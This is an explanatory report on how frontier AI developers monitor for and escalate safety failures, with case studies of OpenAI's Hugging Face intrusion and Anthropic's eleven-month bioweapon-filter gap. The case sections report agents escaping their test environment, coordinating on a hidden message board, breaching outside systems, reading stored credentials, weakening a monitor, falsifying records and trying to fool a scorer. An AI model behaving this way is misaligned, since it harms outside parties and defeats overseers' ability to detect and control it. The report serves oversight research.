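# Internal monitoring and early-warning systems for safety failures at frontier AI developers

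## What an early-warning system in an AI company has to do

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its models are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, answer medical questions and, working as an "agent", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An early-warning system is the set of records, monitors, people and rules that lets such a company learn of a safety failure in time to limit it. The monitors are software, often AI models themselves, that review what a model does and flag suspicious cases. Most of the rest is ordinary company organisation, which determines who keeps the records, who reads the flags and who has the power to stop the work.

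### Why failures can come before release

An AI model can do harm while its developer is still training it, whereas in most dangerous industries the risk comes with the finished product. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where an aircraft endangers people once it starts flying.

An early-warning system has to cover more than training. Developers also run evaluations, in which they give a model difficult or dangerous tasks to find out what it can do, and they use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and that Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in use at least six weeks before announcing it. The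 interval has since shortened for some models. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, though OpenAI may have had it for longer. During internal use, a model may have access to the training infrastructure, the safety tests and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and staff may work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters.

For now, the developer is often the only party able to notice that something has gone wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a company releases a model, users and researchers find its faults and complain in public, but internal use produces no such signals. The little information that gets out is hard to assess. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report by the news site Axios that some unreleased models at OpenAI and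 Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones. The report's sources are anonymous, and Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), a Hungarian article on the Axios reporting, notes the lack of any series of measurements showing how much control over the models has changed.

### Four kinds of safety failure

The plainest safety failure is a model acting outside its permitted scope. During cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, models that were not permitted to leave their test environment gained access to the production systems of three organisations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) records that the company at first failed to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others.

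Safeguards can also stop working. These are measures meant to prevent or limit harm, such as filters, isolated test environments and access rules. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had interfered with an internal monitoring system during coding tasks. Accounts differ on how badly. *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) describes the system as disabled, while *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters text, describes it as weakened and adds that OpenAI did not count the incidents among its most severe.

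It is harder to notice when a model crosses a capability threshold. Developers promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of skill, say at hacking, but the promise is worth little if nobody tests the model at the right time. Suppose a company tests a model in March, finds it just below the threshold, and connects it to better tools in April without testing again. To catch such cases, Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their evaluations at fixed intervals and after each set increase in training compute. According to Portfolio, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that the company had repeatedly put releasing quickly ahead of testing thoroughly, and that it might therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

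Finally, a company can break its own safety policy. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former researchers who had left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it, alleged in August 2024 that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in violation of the company's internal safety procedures. If the allegation is true, no model had misbehaved and no filter had failed, so a monitor that reviews models would have had nothing to flag, and the warning could only have come from people or paperwork.

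### The six steps

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adapts the general risk management cycle from an international standard. The cycle has five stages: planning, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and mitigating risks. Recording, reporting, monitoring and review run alongside all five, and early warning belongs mostly to these activities, which the paper leaves out of its survey to keep it manageable. For an AI company, early warning has six steps: record, detect, assess, escalate, act and learn.

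A company can only find what it has recorded. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which covers systems already in use by customers, calls for both technical records, such as the actions an agent took and any change in its permissions, and organisational records, such as who approved a change and who should have heard about a problem. Investigators can use the logs to find out what the model did, and the approval records help explain why it was able to do it.

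Detection is largely automatic because there is too much activity for staff to review. Running the best monitor on everything is expensive, so developers often apply cheap monitors broadly and keep strong ones for riskier activity. Some monitors work in real time, and others check stored logs later. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure may not apply to agents inside a laboratory, but it is a reason to take staff reports seriously as warnings.

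A person or a program then has to judge whether each flag is real and how serious it is. AI companies have no common severity scale for this, and the more monitors they run, the more alerts their staff must sort.

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. It can fail in software, when a later filter discards a case that an earlier monitor had rightly flagged. The cause can also lie much earlier, in definitions and data. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight escalation criteria on ten incidents and found that the criteria depend on both, so a gap in either becomes a blind spot at the point of escalation. Escalation can also fail because of people. Campos and colleagues observe that managers at every level have reasons to pass good news upwards, so the top of the company receives only a small fraction of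 what it needs to know.

Acting on a warning means stopping a run, withdrawing a permission or taking a model offline. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the purpose of its monitoring as enabling responders to step in before an incident escalates. An OpenAI employee, quoted by thezvi in *openai shares some alignment problems*, said the company had slowed its own research by taking down a well-loved internal system for more testing. It is less clear who has the authority to intervene. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published documents to model a typical developer. They found a named role with authority to widen a model's deployment but none with authority to pause or restrict it, though they concede that such a role may well exist without public mention. *AI Security Priorities*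 (2026) argues that existing models of incident response do not fit frontier AI and that companies need their own written playbooks and rehearsals.

Learning from an incident means finding the cause, repairing the monitor or the rule, and checking the repair. One way to check is a replay test, which runs a monitor over the records of a past incident to see when it would have raised an alert. Companies can also learn from near misses, which cause little or no harm. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

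### How to tell whether it works

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that a monitor reaches. The catch rate is the share of real failures in that activity that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Time to detection runs from the start of a failure to the first flag, and time from detection to action runs from that flag to when someone limits the harm.

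These quantities have to be read together. Take an invented company whose agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks a day, 100 of them harmful. Its monitors cover 90% of the tasks, catch 80% of the harmful ones they cover, and raise a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. If harmful tasks are no more common outside the covered part, the result is:

- real failures flagged: 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72
- false alarms: about 900,000 × 0.001 = 900
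- share of flags that are real: 72 / 972, or about 7%

If staff can read 200 flags a day and pick them at random, they will see about 15 of the 100 failures, even though the monitor flags 80% of those failures. Better sorting of the flags or more reviewers would raise the 15, but a more sensitive monitor might lower it by adding false alarms.

Published catch rates are in a similar range. Charnock and colleagues cite a figure above 80% from Anthropic. They also cite METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, which found that access to a model's written reasoning raised the average rate from 52% to 80%. These rates depend on the test cases, and an agent that tries to hide its actions is harder to catch. Coverage figures also require caution. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the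 tests that the Hugging Face intrusion came from.

The time to detect a failure plus the time to decide on a response must be shorter than the time the failure takes to do serious damage. If an agent can do that damage in twenty minutes, detecting the problem in five minutes and deciding what to do in another ten is fast enough. With the 30-minute monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues took from public documents, even a sound decision would come too late.

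Companies seem to know least about the later stages. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the stage where software summarises flagged cases and people review them. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do, and that nobody can control what they cannot see. That is true, but a company can also detect a failure and do nothing about it.

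### A warning that reaches nobody

Suppose that at nine on a Friday evening, an agent in a long evaluation starts contacting a computer outside the company. The monitor flags it within four minutes. The engineer on duty reads the flag, correctly rates it as serious, and posts it in the evaluation team's channel. The head of that team assumes the security department handles network matters. The security department reads the post and assumes the connection is part of the test. Only a research director may halt the run, and the director receives a summary of incidents every Monday at nine in the morning, so the agent continues for sixty hours.

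The monitor worked about as well as a monitor can, but the company had no rule allowing the engineer on duty to stop any run at once and explain the decision afterwards. Needless stops under such a rule would waste expensive computing time, so the company would have to decide beforehand how many it will tolerate.

### Organisation, accounts and control

Organisational arrangements determine who is responsible and who may stop work. Campos and colleagues propose making a senior manager the "risk owner" for each risk, personally answerable for it, and appointing a separate chief risk officer who challenges the owners' decisions but does not make them. They also want ways for staff to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, because people well below senior management are often the ones who notice a problem.

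Accounting arrangements determine what the company logs, counts and reports. Their central document can be a risk register, which lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, the planned measures and the current risk indicators. A risk indicator is a quantity the company tracks over time, with a threshold that triggers a set response. In a made-up example from Campos and colleagues, the company must have reached a specified level of security by the time a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They admit that such exact links between test scores and real-world risks are still hard to establish.

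Control arrangements check that people follow the rules. For example, someone verifies that last week's monitors ran on everything they should have, or plants a harmless test case to see who reports it. On that Friday evening, the company had no rule about stopping a run. If it had had one but the engineer had never heard of it, that would have been a control failure. A written procedure is little evidence that people follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chip maker Nvidia 75% for its escalation procedures, partly because of passages about what robust protocols and regular drills can achieve.

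### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide these tasks according to the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how the model would apply to an AI company. In the first line, the researchers and product managers who build an AI system also manage its risks, under the executive who heads research or product development. The second line, a risk function together with legal and compliance staff, advises those teams, tracks their figures and challenges their judgement. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management, tests the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors. Without it, outside directors, who work part-time, would depend on what the executives choose to tell them.

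Schuett describes the gap that the Friday warning fell into, where two teams each assume the other is handling the problem. He expects the model to expose some of these gaps, because a company that adopts it has to assign each risk to someone.

The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey, 75% of the internal auditors who knew it said that their organisation followed it. AI research laboratories did not appear to follow it in 2023, judging by public information, and usually had no internal audit unit. Critics say that the first line is rewarded for taking risks, that the second is too close to the first and sees only what the first chooses to show, and that dividing responsibility among several people leaves nobody really responsible. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The existing evidence covers only internal audit. For instance,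 according to a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That sample is small, and the survey measured perception. Schuett still favours the model, but acknowledges that his case rests on plausibility.

Another argument for an internal check is that outside testers have mostly not examined how developers use their own models before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found that these testers examine particular capabilities and safeguards but have little access to this internal use. However, OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

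### Principles and detailed rules

A law that requires such arrangements can be principle-based, stating the result the company must achieve and letting it choose the means, or it can prescribe the means and deadlines in detail. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, combines elements of both approaches, as Delaney and colleagues explain. Developers must describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard for managing them. It does set deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident: 15 days, or 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

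## OpenAI, May to July 2026: early warnings that were not passed on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI realised this on July 20, a week after the intrusion had ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. But in late May, people at OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, and they had looked into related problems twice more before the intrusion began.

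Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from a 37-page technical report and a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside account of what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same day. Two of them work at METR, a testing organisation, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

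### From the first note to the intrusion

The agents could download software from a shared server inside OpenAI's research network. On April 20, according to the table of events in OpenAI's technical report, an agent wrote its own file to that server, the first known case of this. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added more, until agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had a working message board. On May 26 agents got onto the internet through the server. Around that time an internal team saw unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not name the team, say whom it told, or describe any steps that followed.

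On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the shared server during an evaluation with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The next day, a security tool detected scanning on the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue.

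Agent traffic then grew so heavy that the server failed late on July 4. An alert on July 5 brought responders back, and this time they found the administrator rights. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and built a new server. The rebuild also unintentionally cleared the message board. Evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined.

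The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face on July 11 and kept widening their access until July 13. Hugging Face detected and ended the attack on its own, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They suspect that an outside process killed the runs, but they do not know.

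Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16.) At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials, and at 17:37 responders began stopping ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack on its systems, so both companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

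The July 19 alert concerned agents acting against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI writes played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI names no other internal alarm that would have revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence, so it might eventually have worked out the connection.

### How long each step took

The dates in OpenAI's table of events give the following intervals. The late-May observation has no exact date, so the calculation uses May 26.

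| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's first file on the server, April 20 | Internal team's observation, about May 26 | about 36 days |
| Internal team's observation, about May 26 | Security incident opened, July 5 | about 40 days |
| Scanning alert, June 27 | Security incident opened, July 5 | 8 days |
| Evaluations resumed, July 7 | First internal data from Hugging Face, July 11 | 4 days |
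| First internal data from Hugging Face, July 11, 04:38 | Alert at OpenAI, July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert at OpenAI, July 19, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI was slow to act on the forbidden internet access, which its staff noticed at about the time it began. The response took 40 days and closed only one route to the internet, and agents found others within two days. OpenAI missed the intrusion into Hugging Face, detecting it only while investigating something else.

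In the five and a half hours on July 19, agents also read 956 stored keys and passwords and gained administrator control over a research computing cluster. A human team that takes an afternoon to investigate and decide is not slow by ordinary corporate security standards, but these agents had gone from a single Hugging Face machine to control over several clusters in less than 13 hours.

### Monitors that did not run on these tests

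Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors reading its models' written reasoning during many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during the evaluations that led to the intrusion. Those evaluations also ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do and a filter would have spoiled the measurement. That reason cannot explain the lack of monitors, since a monitor that only reads and reports does not change what a model can do. The technical report explains that monitoring had historically concentrated on coding agents rather than research work.

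OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In November 2026, it announced that monitoring now covers all internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

Gaps in monitoring coverage explain the events of July better than those of May and June. The message board first arose in training, and staff saw it despite the gap in coverage. In June, an ordinary security tool raised an alert, and the responders understood what they were seeing. More monitors would have produced more warnings of the kind OpenAI was already receiving and not using.

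After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had shaped the model chiefly responsible. As training went on, agents had probed their surroundings out of bounds more often, and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had also increased. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour, which The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported near the top. The rate of out-of-bounds probing would have made a good risk indicator. If the company had set a threshold for it in advance, it might have had to respond in June, without anybody needing to guess what a particular note on a server meant.

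A New York Times report of September 29 suggests that OpenAI's executives knew about the gap. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the report's opening. According to the report, months before the incident, two employees wrote to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule, and the employees said no new security measures followed. The Times saw the messages, but the account of what happened afterward rests on two people who spoke without permission. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the company. If the report is right, this warning did reach people with the authority to act, and they put the release schedule first.

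### Who knew about the message board

The other warnings did not reach leadership. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. At least two groups had already come across the board, one in late May and the other while responding on June 27. The second group's failure to pass on everything it knew is more surprising, because its members belonged to the response organisation. These on-call staff had connected the scanning, the evaluation and the message board, but eight days later the leaders of the next response to trouble on the same server had only part of that information.

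OpenAI does not explain how this happened. The June finding may have stayed in a closed ticket, or the leaders involved in July may have seen it without understanding why it mattered. The technical report's statement that these things "were not apparent" to the leaders fits either explanation. A shared incident log would fix the first problem, but the second would require someone working with the leaders who knows how models learn.

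### Repairing the server

The responders on July 5 treated the case as a server break-in and handled it well as such. Within about a day, they had cut off the intruder, preserved the evidence, closed the security hole and informed the software's maker. But the intruder was a group of their own company's agents, and the company was about to start tens of thousands more.

Somebody asking about model behaviour would have had different questions, such as why agents in separate runs knew the same trick, whether models had learned in training to look for message boards, and whether they would look for one again. Agents did look for one again, and they rebuilt the board on July 8. Clearing the server had not changed the model they ran on, which OpenAI had trained while the original board was in use, as the company points out.

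Test design also contributed to the problem. The 898 ExploitGym exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on an impossible task kept going and tried riskier approaches. An evaluation team could have listed the never-solved exercises from its own results, but a security responder would hardly have seen such a list as evidence.

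### The new response rules

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the incident. It is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning cases in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. The protocol has four parts in the technical report:

- Triggers graded by severity, which define the behaviours that staff must escalate. Examples are attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
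- A procedure for sorting and passing on warnings, whether they come from a monitor or from an employee.
- A list of the teams that must take part in a response, so that safety and security staff both do.
- Decision rights: who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, and who coordinates notice to affected outsiders.

The strictest new rule covers severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas under the new rule uncertainty about a severe alert is enough reason to pause.

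Such a rule could have made a big difference on July 19. If the 12:03 alert had counted as severe and the page had gone out immediately, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before agents were reading stored keys and passwords. For less serious alerts, the goal is only to notify staff within 30 minutes of detection.

It is less certain that the rule would have changed the outcome on June 27. The alert was true, and the responders correctly worked out what was going on but judged it tolerable. A rule about false alarms offers little guidance on a true alarm that people consider harmless. The response to such an alarm depends on the severity triggers, which OpenAI was still developing in August. The late-May observation raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI promises to sort and escalate what employees notice, but the 30-minute limit starts only when someone is paged, and OpenAI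 has published no deadline for cases where an employee sees something odd in a log.

OpenAI said it was also still building tools to halt a given type of evaluation across the company, and a mechanism to end an evaluation if nobody responded to an alert. The clean-up showed why such tools were needed. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by July 23, but it then found another version still running, which it stopped on July 29.

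Two bodies rank above the responders and help review the repairs: the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders that advises management, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI does not say when either first heard about the May observation.

### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues, who had access that outsiders rarely get, spent six days at OpenAI, spoke at some length with nine researchers, and worked through about 1,300 records of agent runs and 1.2 million message board entries. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy.

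The investigation answered seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour between June 26 and July 13, and did not cover who knew what at OpenAI. Those dates exclude the observation in May and the alert of July 19. The agreement also excluded the quality of the safeguards, of OpenAI's own inquiry and of its planned repairs. METR had earlier called for a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would trace the behaviour back to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies address those causes, and could take weeks or months.

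The investigators also could not run the model that had done most of the damage. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught a number of its errors and expect that they missed others. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted. In the PDF edition, Wijk and colleagues also disclose that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that not wanting to discourage future invitations influenced some of their drafting decisions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

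OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed by agents to falsify their records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records they received. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may be describing different logs. The difference matters for early warning because falsified records make monitors and replay tests less reliable.

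So apart from the Times's reporting, OpenAI is the only source for the history of the warnings inside the company. Its accounts differ on how far it was at fault. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post it writes that they "should" have, which concedes that staff had enough to go on at the time. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, uses the milder "could".

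IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) is blunter. Working from the same published documents as everyone else, its security experts find significant gaps in monitoring and governance, and complain that it is still unclear which controls the industry should adopt. A reader of the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticized the terms of access and asked for investigators with the reach and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, or, failing that, legislation to make companies submit to investigation. Such an investigator could have asked for the staff messages of May 26 and June 27, which would settle most of what remains unclear.

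### Which warnings staff could have acted on

The people on duty did not know which entries in the timeline would matter, as readers do now. The stray file of April 20 meant nothing by itself, and there is no sign that anyone saw it. Much the same is true of the May 12 note, which a reviewer might well have taken for a curiosity.

In late May, by contrast, a team saw that certain agents had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to keep them off it, and it could have reported this without any theory about cooperating agents. OpenAI mentions only one agent on the message board at that point, so the team probably could not see the scale of the problem. Some other work in the same environment was allowed to use the web, and the word "disallowed" may reflect what investigators established later. Still, the team could have passed on what it saw in one message.

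The clearest case is June 27, when the responders had the right explanation two weeks before the intrusion. Each exercise gave the agents a particular target, and the shared server was not one of them. This weakens the best argument for the responders' decision not to pause, which is that a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so an engineer who stopped every suspicious run would soon have stopped them all. A pause might also have led the responders to the administrator rights that agents had gained the day before, which went unnoticed until July 5.

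The restart on July 7 is harder to judge. The agents escaped again through a previously unknown weakness, so more careful patching would probably not have stopped them. OpenAI could have withheld the model trained during the message-board weeks or switched on its existing monitors before the restart, but it is unclear whether its leaders would have done either if they had known about the board.

By July 16 it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but the company had announced an attack by autonomous AI agents. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had removed its own agents from a server they had taken over. OpenAI nevertheless inquired about the attack as a possible victim. If it had searched its own network records on July 17, it might have avoided the events of July 19.

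OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts the on-call staff investigated and rightly dismissed in those weeks, which makes it harder to judge their decision of June 27. The decision looks careless if there were only five, but with five hundred, any overloaded reviewer would eventually make that sort of mistake, and sorting the alerts better would help more than telling people to be more careful.

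## Anthropic, May 2025 to April 2026: a safeguard that was off for eleven months

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to keep Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where outside workers talk to the models and rate their answers. There was apparently no warning during those eleven months, whereas OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion and did too little with them.

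Anthropic disclosed the failure on August 14, 2026, in its *Risk Report* (2026), the company's second periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. Most press coverage led with the report's higher rating for the risk that models act against their developer's intentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) treats the missing filters as the most serious disclosure in the report.

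### What was switched off

The filters are programs called classifiers, which check conversations for signs of weapons work and block the dangerous ones. The gap dated from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this protection, because the filters had never run on the feedback platforms.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant for internal use only. It turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers flagged. As The Next Web points out, nobody could have found the dangerous conversations afterwards without going back to the raw transcripts.

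About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only score a fixed set of answers. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet these people, and it says many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. In a footnote, the company concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

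### Why nobody noticed

Anthropic now writes that its first report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning a place where somebody could use a model to do harm. The filters had already been missing for nine months by then, so the omission did not cause the gap, but it suggests that the people responsible for the filters had not thought of the platforms as a risk either, and that nobody was assigned to check them. The three lines model might not have helped, since it assigns owners only to risks that somebody has identified.

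The lack of alerts would not have looked odd. When Anthropic later used another model to search the eleven months of transcripts, it found 1,197 that called for a closer look, or three to four a day. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the models. Ordinary feedback work accounted for 62, about one every five or six days. If those 62 had arrived at random, roughly one week in four would have had none, even with working filters. The original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer transcripts.

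There was also no sudden change to notice, because a chart of daily alerts on these platforms would have been at zero from the start. If the filters had run until September and then stopped, the chart would have shown a drop.

Red-teamers on the platforms, whose job is to provoke harmful answers so that the company can learn to prevent them, could have noticed that a filter was missing. They produced hundreds of the conversations that the later search picked out, and no filter stopped them. They may have assumed that this was deliberate, since a tester learns little about a model from a blocked conversation. Ordinary workers who got an answer had no way of knowing that a filter should have blocked it.

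### A daily comparison

Accountants have a standard way to find errors of this sort, called reconciliation. They compare two records of the same activity from different sources, such as a firm's cash book and its bank statement, and someone has to explain every difference. An AI company can likewise compare the number of exchanges on each platform with the number its filters have checked.

Over eleven months, 133 million exchanges average about 400,000 a day. The number on the first day may have been lower, but the number checked would still have been zero. The table shows what a comparison could have looked like, with invented figures in the first two rows.

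| Where people use the models | Exchanges that day | Exchanges the filters checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | 30,000,000 | 29,998,500 | 1,500 |
| Business customers' software | 20,000,000 | 19,999,200 | 800 |
| Human feedback platforms | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |

The company has to compare the figures platform by platform, because the filters checked 99.2% of exchanges across the whole table, and a manager who saw only that number might well be satisfied. OpenAI's published coverage figure is also an overall one.

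The filters also have to log every exchange they check, including the harmless ones, because a log of alerts alone looks the same whether a filter is finding nothing or not running. The traffic count has to come from a separate source, such as the servers that run the models. If the filter software supplied both the traffic count and the count of checked exchanges, the setting that turned it off could have reduced both to zero, and they would have matched. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it had the data for an independent count all along.

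### The register behind the comparison

A reconciliation covers only the platforms the company has listed. If Anthropic had run one every day using the list of risk surfaces behind its February report, it would have found nothing wrong.

The comparison therefore needs a register of safeguards, with an entry for every place where someone can use a model. Each entry would list the models available there, who can use them, who vetted those users, which safeguards must run, any exemptions, and who is responsible for all of this. Unlike a risk register, which starts from dangers that somebody has thought of, it would include a platform even if nobody can think of a way to misuse it.

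Entries can still be missing. The company can look for them by subtracting the computing power that the registered platforms use from the total that its models use, then investigating the difference. In the invented example, though, the feedback platforms make up only 0.8% of the exchanges, which could be mistaken for measurement error. Listing every credential that gives access to a model and checking which entry it belongs to would be more reliable, but would take more work.

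Exemptions are another weak point. Anthropic's own teams worked on the same infrastructure as the outside raters, and some safety research needs the filters off. If somebody had recorded the feedback platforms as exempt, the exemption would have seemed to explain the daily difference of 400,000. With an expiry date on each exemption, someone would at least have had to choose to renew it.

The count also shows only that a filter ran. To learn whether the filter can detect a dangerous request, staff have to plant test messages on each platform and see whether it blocks them.

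### What the review could establish

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, go through every message that people had sent on the platforms in those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) report where they came from:

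- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random.
- 62 came from neither, and staff read all of them.

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasons that real help with a biological weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks.

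This is good evidence that nobody misused the platforms openly, especially as the search covered all the messages, but it is weaker evidence about a careful attacker. The conversations were short, but the average person had 2,660 exchanges. In the same report, according to rud.is, Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because each request in a weapons project can look harmless, and the purpose may be clear only when someone reads the requests together. A search that judges each conversation by itself would miss such a project, and none of the press accounts mentions a search that grouped conversations by person.

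thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that an attacker would need weeks. Someone who has already solved most of the problems in building a weapon may be stuck on only one or two, and a single conversation might be enough to get past them.

The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention than they got. Anthropic's footnote mentions a red-teaming job as a way for an attacker to gain access, and such an attacker would have asked much the same questions as honest colleagues. Yet staff read only 30 of these transcripts. If the 30 came from the 378 that the model had flagged, finding nothing malicious in them shows, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 34 of the 378 were malicious. It is hardly plausible that so many were, but even one would matter. A small team could have read all 378 in perhaps a few days, although even a close reader might not be able to tell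 an attacker's questions from a tester's.

### The corrected rating and the gaps not yet found

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone produce known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low". It now says the risk at that time was "low". Clubic reports the current rating as low but not negligible.

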